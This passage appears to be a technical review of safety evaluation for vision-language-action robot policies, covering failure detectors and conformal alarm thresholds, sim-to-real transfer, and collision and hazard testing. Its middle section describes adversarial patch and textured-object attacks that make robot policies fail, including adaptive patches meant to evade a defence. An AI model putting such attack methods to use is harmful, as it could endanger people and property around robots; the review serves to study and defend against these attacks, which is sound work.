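*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector of the same name, on which several later ones build. At each step it takes the activations of the policy's last layer, just before the network turns them into movements, and combines them into one vector e. A small network g converts this vector into a number, and the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

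s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

This version is called SAFE-MLP. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its score is between 0 and 1.

The training labels record only whether each rollout succeeded. SAFE-MLP's loss sums t − s_t over the steps of failed rollouts and s_t over the steps of successful ones. Training therefore pushes the score up throughout a failed rollout, including the steps before anything has gone wrong. These labels take little work to collect because nobody has to mark the moment of failure. However, the detector also learns from what happens after a mistake, such as an empty gripper travelling to the plate, and recognising that doesn't help prevent the mistake.

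### Accuracy in simulation and on a Franka arm

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three policies in LIBERO's ten long tasks, on Open-π0 in SimplerEnv, and on a version of π0-FAST, fine-tuned on DROID, that controlled a physical Franka arm. On the arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks. In every setting they held out some tasks (three of the 13 on the arm) to test SAFE on tasks it had not been trained on.

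LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds, so failed rollouts last longest, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, each LIBERO rollout was scored only up to the length of the shortest rollout for the same task.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random failed rollout higher than a random successful one. Random guessing gives 50%.

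| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, seen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Open-π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 86.8% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 58.7% |

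On seen tasks, SAFE worked about as well on the physical arm as in simulation. The physical result is arguably more convincing because every physical task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so recognising the task could not help a detector predict failure. In SimplerEnv, the policy's success rate ranged from 40% to 88% across tasks, so recognising the difficult ones would have helped.

On unseen tasks, SAFE was much less accurate on the physical arm than in simulation. Gu and colleagues suspect that the physical tasks were more varied and that their failures had less in common. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, the simulated arm usually made unstable movements, and the activations from different tasks gathered in one region. The researchers found no such region in the physical data. So activations contain information about failure on hardware too, but the evidence that this information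 is similar from task to task is much weaker than in simulation.

In the simulated LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, before the arm could have made a mistake. The detector was probably responding to something about the scene or instruction that made failure likely, and that signal may not predict failure in other scenes.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) tested SAFE again with another policy, GR00T N1.7, and a Kinova arm. It counted an alarm as correct only if it came no later than the failure, and averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20% on this measure. SAFE-LSTM scored 65% on seen tasks and 40% on unseen ones in simulation, compared with 45% and 25% on the arm. The paper's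 own detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the steps before a failure. It did better than SAFE-LSTM on entirely new skills in simulation (39% against 30%) but scored only 26% on unseen physical tasks.

Both teams trained new detectors for the physical arm. Their results show that the method can work on hardware, at least for familiar tasks, but they don't show that a detector trained in simulation would work there.

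### Choosing the alarm threshold

To use a score, a laboratory has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. SAFE and most of its successors use conformal prediction, a way of setting the threshold from a sample of earlier scores. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Collect n successful rollouts that the detector did not train on. These are the calibration rollouts.
2. Record the highest score that each one reached.
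3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score of a new rollout exceeds the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains why this works. Suppose the new rollout also succeeds. If it is exchangeable with the 99 calibration rollouts, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their joint probability distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has probability 5/100. This is true even if the detector is very poor.

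For α = 0.05, the procedure needs at least 19 calibration rollouts. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score. With 18, k would still be 19, but there is no 19th score. On the Kinova arm, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, so they could not set α below about 0.07.

The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. A laboratory has only one set, so its actual false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8%. In 14 simulated runs on familiar tasks with a target of 15%, Podolinsky and colleagues measured an average rate of 14.2%, but the rate exceeded 15% in six runs.

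SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time because the running total in SAFE-MLP rises even during successful rollouts. The threshold at each step is the average score of successful rollouts plus a margin, set so that a new successful rollout should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. A changing threshold is less suitable when rollouts of the same task vary greatly in length, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which tested another detector on six physical tasks, used constant thresholds.

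### Why a threshold from simulation loses its guarantee

Simulated calibration rollouts are not exchangeable with a new physical rollout. Any consistent difference between simulated and physical scores makes some ranks for the new score more likely than others, and camera noise alone could cause such a difference.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory calibrates a detector on 99 simulated successes and uses the 95th smallest score, 0.60, as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On the robot, camera noise raises every score by 0.10 without affecting the arm's performance. A successful rollout now triggers an alarm if it would have scored more than 0.50 in simulation, as 19 of the 99 did, so the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%.

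If the noise lowered every score by 0.10 instead, the detector would raise fewer false alarms, but a failure that would have scored 0.65 in simulation would score 0.55 on the robot, and the detector would miss it. Another 10,000 simulated rollouts would not help in either case, because they would only determine the simulated threshold more precisely.

The shift from simulated to real data can be large. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) applied conformal prediction to networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. It used 1,000 synthetic images to calculate error margins that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On real images, the margins needed to be 1.2 to 13 times as wide to reach 90%.

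A change of task can break the guarantee even without a change from simulation to hardware. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on seen tasks and ran it on unseen ones, it raised more false alarms than the target allowed in three of five settings, including the physical arm. In simulation, Podolinsky and colleagues found that a threshold of the kind SAFE uses, with a target of 30%, produced false alarms in 54% of successful rollouts on unseen tasks. Conditions can also drift on a single robot, for example if its motors overheat.

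Some versions of conformal prediction tolerate some difference between calibration and use, but they require a bound ε on how far the two distributions can differ (*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Estimating ε for a particular robot requires physical rollouts, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. It would usually be simpler to use those rollouts to set a new threshold. Nineteen physical successes are enough for a 5% target under the same conditions, provided that the score still separates successes from failures.

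### Detectors trained in simulation

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether the score carries over. They trained a SAFE-style detector on π0's activations in LIBERO, then set its threshold with physical rollouts on DROID hardware. Both the simulated and the physical rollouts included distractor objects and reworded instructions. They compared this detector with one trained and calibrated entirely on a smaller set of physical rollouts.

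The main measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the detector trained in simulation scored 0.523 on the robot, and the one trained on physical data scored 0.478. This suggests that some of what a detector learns in simulation is useful on hardware, even though the robot's policy had been fine-tuned further on 20 physical demonstrations.

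The evidence is weaker than the comparison implies. In the paper's main experiment, a detector whose physical training and calibration data both included distractors and reworded instructions scored 0.541, so simulated training was not clearly better. Raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.732, because most rollouts failed. The 0.541 is an average that includes some very cautious thresholds that miss most failures, but even at its most sensitive setting the physically trained detector scored only 0.665. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that adding varied rollouts does not restore the formal guarantee.

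Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, moved a complete detector from simulation to real footage without refitting it. The detector reads the internal layers of a separate vision-language model, not the policy's own activations, and judges a finished rollout from a few images. They trained it to detect when a robot had done something other than what it was instructed to do. For the real test, they used recorded DROID demonstrations and paired half of them with the wrong instruction to create "failures".

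The table gives the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector flagged as failures. Both are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall of the version with two camera views. The "heads" are the small classifiers attached to the model's layers.

| Heads trained on | Tested on | Successes flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 8% | 84% |
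| Simulation | Real footage | 68% | 92% |
| Real footage | Real footage | 30% | 79% |

Without refitting, the detector caught nearly all the real failures but also flagged two thirds of the successes. Real images would produce this pattern if they raised the detector's scores, as in the hypothetical example. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false alarms, but Grislain and colleagues retrained the heads instead, so it is unclear how well the original scores still separated failures from successes.

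A detector may transfer more easily if it doesn't depend on images. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) describes one that predicts from the recorded trajectory whether a robot will fit a wrench onto a nut. The researchers trained it in simulation and used it on a real robot without retraining. With the detector, the robot succeeded in fewer steps than with a rule that restarted the attempt after a fixed time. The researchers could not transfer a second version directly because the real robot ran at a different control frequency.

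Other detectors are trained without examples of failure. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns what successful rollouts look like and raises an alarm when a new one looks too different. Its best versions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. The small gap is encouraging, but each detector monitored a policy that performed only one task. When Gu and colleagues adapted FAIL-Detect's two best scoring methods to VLA activations, both were close to chance on unseen physical tasks, with ROC-AUCs of 52% and 46%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes a similar approach, looking for unusual observations together with uncertain actions, and has also been used only with single-task policies.

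None of these studies showed that a detector fitted to a VLA's activations in simulation works on a robot with its score and threshold unchanged. They showed that the method works when researchers refit it. In one case, refitting only the threshold may preserve some of the detector's accuracy.

### Missed failures

Conformal thresholds limit false alarms but not missed failures, so a low false-alarm rate on a robot is not evidence that the detector works. A detector that scored rollouts at random would meet a 5% false-alarm target but catch only about 5% of failures.

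Podolinsky and colleagues tried to guarantee both the false-alarm rate and the rate of timely detection. For each of 181 possible thresholds, they counted how many successful calibration rollouts triggered an alarm and how many failed ones triggered one in time. They kept a threshold only if statistical tests supported both targets, with an overall confidence of 90%. If no threshold passed, the procedure returned none.

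The guarantees were modest even in simulation. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the strongest guarantee achieved in at least half of the 14 runs was that the detector would catch 35% of failures in time. The detectors actually did better than this on familiar tasks, catching 58% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, no run produced a usable threshold.

They did not attempt this on the physical arm because they had too few successful rollouts. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarms in 14 successful rollouts about 4% of the time. Their test accepted a threshold only if that probability was at most 0.25%, so even a detector with no alarms in all 14 would not have passed.

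The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the policy fails. If π is the failure rate, β the guaranteed share of failures caught and α the limit on false alarms, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

In the simulated calibration data, about 58% of rollouts failed, so with β = 0.35 and α = 0.20, at least 71% of alarms should be correct. If a policy failed in only 10% of rollouts on a robot, the same guarantees would ensure only that at least 16% of alarms are correct. Even if both error rates carried over perfectly from simulation, an operator could stop the robot about six times for every failure caught.

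## Adversarial patches and objects

An adversarial patch is an image optimized to make a neural network misread a scene. A moved bowl or a dimmer lamp can make a policy fail by accident, but an attacker searches for the input that does the most harm. The attacker usually designs the patch on one model, called the surrogate, and may then use it against another, called the victim. Several laboratories have reported that patches make VLAs fail almost every time in simulation, and some have also tested them on physical robot arms.

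### Real images, simulated victims

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed patches using OpenVLA and pasted them into the camera images of other models in LIBERO. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. The table shows success rates over 400 rollouts per condition.

| Victim | No patch | Patch designed on simulated images | Patch designed on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
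| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four sub-suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per sub-suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but the label refers only to the images used to design the patch. All these rollouts ran in LIBERO, so 40.25% is not the success rate of a real arm.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested patches designed on real images against simulated victims. They argue that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and they designed the patches so that the network would mistake them for the arm. Across 12 victims, with 500 rollouts each, these patches raised the average failure rate from 13.0% to 63.7%.

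Failure rates varied widely around that average, depending on the model. The four OpenVLA victims failed 99.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for four versions of UniVLA and 17.8% for four versions of CronusVLA. The surrogate was the general OpenVLA model, and its close relation to the four OpenVLA victims probably made them easier to attack.

Patches designed on simulated images did about as well, with an average failure rate of 61.6% on the 11 victims other than the surrogate. Switching from real to rendered images therefore doesn't weaken every attack, although it clearly weakened Lu, Yu and colleagues' attack against OpenVLA-OFT. Neither comparison tests the effects of printing, glare or camera blur, because both used digitally inserted patches.

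### Printed patches in front of real arms

Lu, Yu and colleagues ran one test on a physical robot, which they describe as qualitative. They tried three tasks three times each with a patch in view, and the robot failed every time. This shows that a patch can stop a policy on hardware even when the attacker has no access to the policy's internals. Nine attempts are too few to show how often this happens, because the robot's true success rate with the patch could still be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). They also don't report the robot's success rate without a patch.

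*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest results from physical trials. They ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm, with 50 trials per condition. A printed patch reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Each drop is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so chance cannot explain either one. In the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA's average success rate with their patches was similar, at about 19%, although the tasks differed. The attack requires information from inside the victim model, so these results don't apply to an attacker who has access only to a different model.

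Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a natural-looking patch on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch was the cause, because a motor fault or a change in daylight is unlikely to have matched that timing. However, they report this result for only one task and give no success counts.

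Han and colleagues found that even an ordinary image of the same kind raised failure rates in LIBERO, from 23.5% to 39.5% for OpenVLA and from 14.5% to 20.8% for π0-FAST. The physical experiments compared the designed patch only with no patch, so part of each drop in success may come from having any unfamiliar picture in view. That probably doesn't account for drops of 50 or 60 percentage points, but it matters more for smaller effects.

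### A textured sphere on an ALOHA robot

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used an object instead of a flat patch. They designed a texture for a sphere with a 3 cm radius in the RoboTwin simulator, then printed the sphere and placed it in front of a two-armed ALOHA robot. They tested the policies π0 and RDT, another model for two-armed robots.

The paper lists a "transfer rate" for each task, which turns out to be the drop in success on the robot divided by the drop in the simulator's easier mode. When RDT had to grab a roller, for example, the sphere lowered success by 32 points on the robot and 39 in simulation, so the transfer rate was 32/39, or 82.1%. The paper misdescribes the averages of these rates over five tasks when it says that success rates on the robot "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%" compared with simulation.

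The next table gives the success rates themselves, averaged over the same five tasks.

| Policy and setting | No sphere | Sphere | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulator | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0, simulator | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0, robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

The sphere lowered the success rate by fewer percentage points on the robot than in simulation, but the robot also had a lower success rate without the sphere. Relative to those baselines, the drop was slightly larger on the robot. A transfer rate of about 80% therefore doesn't mean that the attack was a fifth weaker on hardware.

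How closely the simulated and physical results match depends on which simulated condition is used. RoboTwin also has a harder mode with random lighting, materials and clutter, in which the sphere removed more than 90% of both policies' successes on these tasks. Although this mode looks more like a real workspace, relying on it would have overestimated the physical effect.

The ten individual transfer rates are also surprisingly uniform, all between 79.3% and 84.1%. The paper doesn't state how many physical trials it used, but even with 100 per condition, RDT's drop from 28% to 10% when picking up two bottles would have a standard error of about 5 points. That task's transfer rate could then easily have been 60% or 105%. The fall in success is plausible, but the narrow range is not a reliable guide to how well another object would transfer.

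Yang and colleagues also did not test a plain sphere. In simulation, the final texture lowered RDT's success by 32 points, while others lowered it by as little as 8, so most of the simulated effect probably came from the texture. There is no such comparison for the real robot.

### Why a physical attack might be weaker

Lu, Yu and colleagues think attacks are harder to transfer to physical robots for two reasons. Real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones, so a single patch has to work across a wider range of images. Real robots also smooth their trajectories and have some mechanical redundancy, which can partly compensate for disturbed commands, whereas a simulated arm follows the network's output almost directly.

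The second reason is plausible for some attacks. If a controller follows the average of the last five commands, a patch that shifts commands 1 cm alternately left and right moves that average by only 0.2 cm. But a patch that shifts every command 1 cm left moves the average by the full 1 cm. Smoothing also doesn't counter a patch that makes the arm stay still.

However, smoothing cannot explain the difference between 5.75% and 40.25% in their own results, because neither test used a physical arm. Only the first reason could apply, and the two patches also came from different versions of OpenVLA.

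Results from other studies are mixed. The sphere removed about the same share of successes in simulation and on hardware. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier patch attack, UADA, reached a 100% failure rate in simulation and a success rate of just over 43% in physical trials, though the two measures may not be the same. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tests a related attack, UPA, on OpenVLA. UPA reduced average success from 68% to 5% in the LIBERO simulation, removing 93% of successes, and from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20 on a WidowX arm, removing 74%.

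Some attacks seem to lose strength on hardware, but these comparisons also differ in tasks and policy weights. A laboratory could isolate the effect of smoothing by running the same policy and printed patch on the same arm, with smoothing on and off.

### A defence based on the joint sensors

A patch can change what the camera records but not what the sensors in the robot's joints measure. Wang, Xu and Li use this to detect attacks. From the joint readings and the camera's calibration, their program calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then checks which parts of the image the policy's vision encoder represents as arm-like, and calculates

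D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²)

Here πₖ is the share of the arm-likeness in image region k, and dₖ is that region's distance from the nearest place where the arm should be. If 90% of the arm-likeness is in the right place and 10% is 100 pixels away, D = √(0.1 × 100²), or about 32 pixels. When D exceeds a threshold, the program hides the suspicious regions from the encoder.

In LIBERO, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success under the UPA attack from 5% to 62%, close to the 68% without an attack. The physical test covered only one task and one attack. A WidowX arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, and with the defence it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials, compared with 5 without it. The program detected the attack in all 20.

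This is good evidence that the defence works against that patch on hardware. It also gives some physical support to the idea behind *VLA-Hijack*, because the detector could only have worked if the patch disturbed the network's representation of the arm's position. But 20 detections out of 20 are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, and the account of the physical experiment gives no false-alarm rate for trials without a patch.

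An attacker who knows about the defence is a harder test. Wang, Xu and Li tried two such attacks, both only in simulation (LIBERO). The harder they made the patch avoid detection, the less damage it did, until it was about as harmful as random noise. They acknowledge that their method would not stop every attack, because a patch could mislead the policy about the object it should grasp while leaving its representation of the arm intact.

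### One patch against all patches

One patch that makes a policy fail is enough to show that the policy is vulnerable, but showing that a defence works requires ruling out every patch an attacker could use. If a patch makes a defended policy fail on a real robot, that refutes the claim that the defence works, however many simulated attacks it has stopped.

A limit calculated from random rollouts doesn't close this gap, because patches from seven published attacks are not a random sample of the patches a future attacker will try.

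Testing a model against only a few attacks can make it look more robust than it is. In simulation, π0 succeeded in 92% of rollouts without an attack and still succeeded in 76% when Wang, Xu and Li tried the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch*. Under the method from *VLA-Hijack*, it succeeded in only 21%. Anyone who had tried only the first method would have thought π0 fairly robust. CronusVLA's low failure rate could likewise depend on which attacks were tried.

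A simulated failure rate is also weak evidence of how often attacks will make real robots fail. The 99.8% failure rate for OpenVLA applies only when the patch is in view. If such a patch appeared in one of every 10,000 rollouts and worked 90% of the time, attacks would cause failures in 0.009% of rollouts. We can't learn from a simulator how often people will place patches, and that rate could rise quickly once an attack became known.

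A defence can lose effectiveness on hardware for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as delay. Zhu and colleagues' defence, RECLAIM, raised OpenVLA's success rate under the UADA attack from 0% to 52.9% in LIBERO, but each decision takes 549 milliseconds on average. That delay doesn't affect the result in a simulator that pauses during each decision, but a real robot's surroundings can change in that time.

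A mathematical guarantee can support a stronger claim than a list of defeated attacks. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that any patch up to a certain size is completely hidden by at least one of them. It certifies an action only if adding any second mask changes the action by no more than a set tolerance. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so a certified action is always close to one the policy would have chosen from an image with the patch erased. The proof holds for any pattern, printer or lighting.

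On a physical robot, the guarantee depends on how large the patch appears to each protected camera. A patch that spans 40 pixels when the wrist camera is 60 cm away spans about 120 at 20 cm, and may be too large for any mask to hide. The certificate also covers only the commands, so a robot can execute certified actions and still drop the object. A laboratory can't print and test every possible pattern, but it can measure how large a patch appears at the closest distance the camera will reach.

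## Collisions and hazardous actions

A robot can complete its task and still do harm, for instance by closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, and a success rate doesn't show this. Researchers studying harm therefore look for contact with people or fragile things, excessive force, and dangerous choices of object or movement. Simulation is attractive because nobody gets hurt, but the danger of testing on real robots also discourages laboratories from checking the results on hardware.

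### A video model in place of a physics engine

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested robot policies inside a video generator. They started with Veo 2, which makes videos from text, and trained it further on robot recordings so that it could predict what the cameras of a two-armed ALOHA 2 robot would show. A simulated rollout repeats four steps:

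1. The policy receives the instruction and the images from four cameras (one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist), and outputs a one-second action chunk.
2. The video model receives the current images and the poses that the arms would take if they carried out those actions.
3. Starting from random noise, the model removes the noise in steps until it has a short video of the scene with the arms in those poses. It generates all four views as tiles of one picture, so that they stay consistent.
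4. The policy receives the new images and chooses its next actions.

Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The model has learned from recordings what usually happens when a gripper closes on a banana or a bag, and nothing in this loop explicitly calculates mass, friction or force. Researchers therefore don't have to build a 3D model of every object, which helps a lot with hands, liquids and other things that physics engines handle poorly.

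### Searching edited scenes for hazards

The team only had to edit a photograph to put a hazard in a scene. An image generator changed the overhead view according to a written description, and another version of Veo generated the other three views. The policy then ran in the edited scene as it would in any other.

The team used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter the proposed scenes. They kept a scene only if it contained a hazard, if judging the danger required both the image and the request, and if something about the situation was ambiguous. For example, "Pick up the bottle" is ambiguous when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. They left out requests whose wording alone shows they are dangerous, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without simulating the robot.

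Choromanski and colleagues describe two hazards they found in the videos and then reproduced on the robot with props. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close the laptop, it did so without first removing the scissors, which could have broken the screen.

### Evidence about rankings and evidence about safety

The team measured task success in more than 1,600 physical trials, with eight versions of the policy and five tasks. The video model ranked the policies accurately and its scores correlated strongly with the real ones, although it underestimated success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success most.

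For the safety tests, the team doesn't report the number of physical trials, the rate of unsafe behaviour, or the number of predicted hazards that failed to appear on the robot. The two reproduced hazards show that the policy can behave in these ways on hardware, but they don't show how reliable the video model is as a safety test.

Suppose that a laboratory tests 200 edited scenes and the video model predicts harm in 30. Suppose also that harm would occur on the robot in 20 of those 30 scenes and in 15 of the other 170. Two thirds of the model's warnings would be correct, but it would miss 15 of the 35 real hazards. Two successful reproductions on the robot would be consistent with this level of accuracy, but also with a much higher or lower one. To find the missed hazards, the laboratory would also have to run the robot in some of the scenes where the model predicted no harm.

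The good ranking results only weakly support the safety predictions. A ranking averages over many rollouts, so occasional errors in the video matter little, while a collision may depend on a centimetre of movement in a few frames. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact with small objects remains difficult for the model. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Google also removed unsafe content from Veo's original training data, which may have left the model with few examples of accidents.

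If the predicted success rates are low because generated grasps fail too often, the model will also underestimate hazards that begin with a successful grasp, such as picking up a knife by its blade.

*RoboTrustBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses in other video models, which could produce severely deformed objects. It attributes such errors to training that rewards realistic images without explicitly teaching physical constraints. *When World Models Lie* (2026) shows that errors in a learned model cause a safety filter to put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the wrong place. Its method compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes and intervenes earlier when the errors are large. The researchers tested this method on a physical Franka arm, so a learned model's errors can be useful information while the robot is running.

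Scoring is another source of error. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise present and imminent collisions in video clips. The best model score on either task was 56%, and an expert human scored only 74%. A person watching a generated video may therefore misjudge whether the gripper touched the hand, even if the video is accurate.

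### A collision cost that training can limit

Physics-based simulators avoid that difficulty because they record contacts automatically. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such records to train a policy to cause less harm. Its simulated robot moves through furnished homes, where its task is to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Five rules define unsafe behaviour.

| Hazard | What the simulator counts |
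|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space |
| Blind spot | A collision with something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see |
| Fragile collection | Contact that disturbs a dense group of objects |
| Critical point | Disturbing an object that was close to falling |
| Dangerous equipment | Contact with an item on a list of hazardous objects |

Each violation costs 1, and everything else costs 0. The total cost of a rollout is

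C = Σₖ Σₜ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ)

where cₖ is the cost under rule k for the state s and action a at time step t. A robot that pushes against a door for ten steps in a narrow hallway can thus run up a cost of 10, while one that knocks a knife off a table may incur a cost of 1.

Training maximises task reward while keeping the average cost below a limit b. Zhang and colleagues set b at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier policy trained only for task performance. For finding objects, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. In simplified form, the policy maximises

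reward − λ × (cost − b)

and after each round of training the penalty weight changes to

λ + α × (cost − b)

where α is a small step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ grows and violations become more expensive to the policy. Once the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and the policy can concentrate on the task again. This adjustable penalty gave higher success rates than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

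The table compares the two policies in homes that neither had seen in training.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 | 85% |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 | 95% |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall reduction of 83.58%. This is the reduction in the sum of the three costs, so the last task, which has by far the highest cost, affects it most.

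The limit applies to the average cost, so 99 rollouts with zero cost and one with a cost of 200 would satisfy a limit of 2.3, because their average is 2. SafeVLA did not behave this way in the tests, where its worst rollout had about a thirty-fifth of the cost of FLaRe's worst. But the method does not rule it out, and *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft goal with no hard limit while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a later training method that switches from pursuing the task to recovery when the robot nears an unsafe state. This method reduced the cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA.

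### What a simulated collision count measures

A cost like this is useful for training because it distinguishes dangerous successes from safe ones. In one simulated example on the *SafeVLA* website, a baseline robot fetching a bowl pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly jams its arm against a drawer. It still gets the bowl, so the rollout would be perfect if judged by success rate alone.

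The cost does not account for force, speed or the price of repair. In the published pseudocode, the rule for fragile collections is based on dense clusters of movable objects, so a pile of cushions could qualify as well as a tray of wine glasses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity depends on context and chose equal costs for simplicity.

The SafeVLA paper also tested whether its policy had merely learned to satisfy the five original safety rules. GPT-4 read records of unsafe rollouts and proposed five new rules, such as not knocking over any object. The total cost under the new rules was 11.14 for FLaRe and 0.53 for SafeVLA. This test is less independent than it seems, because the original rules already caught 95% to 100% of the violations that the new ones flagged.

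Simulators can also miscount contacts. *VLPSA* (2026) tested a filter that steers an arm away from obstacles, in a simulator that sometimes reported contact between objects that were visibly apart. The objects actually overlapped in 89% of the reported collisions without the filter and 41% of those with it. If the filter cut reported collisions from 100 to 50, for example, real overlaps would fall from 89 to about 20, so the reported count would understate the filter's benefit.

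How a simulator handles collisions can also change the measured benefit of a safety measure. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) tested a collision guard on robots that navigate by written instructions. Simulators for this task commonly let a robot slide along an obstacle it hits, and under that rule the guard did not change success rates. When collisions stopped the robot from moving forward, the guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. A real robot that hits a chair may neither slide along it nor stop, since the chair can move or fall over.

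### Collisions counted on physical robots

Zhang and colleagues deployed a SafeVLA policy on a physical two-armed robot for one picking task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but give no trial counts, collision rate or comparison with another policy. The physical setup also converted camera images into estimates of object positions, whereas the policies in the main simulated tests worked from colour images. The demonstration shows that a policy trained this way can avoid obstacles on hardware, but not whether the cost falls by anything like 84% there. Zhang and colleagues call for extensive physical validation.

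Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, provide better evidence that a reduction in collisions can carry over from simulation to real hardware. They trained a small policy in simulation to sit between a VLA and the arm. It receives the VLA's intended path, the state of the arm, and the position and size of each nearby obstacle, then adjusts the path or waits. In simulation, π0.5 alone collided in 59% to 93% of rollouts, depending on the task and on whether the obstacles moved. With VLA-Stem, it collided in 8% to 34%.

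On the physical robot, collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40% without further training of the small added policy. Each rate comes from 15 trials and has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The transfer was probably easier because this policy uses obstacle positions instead of images.

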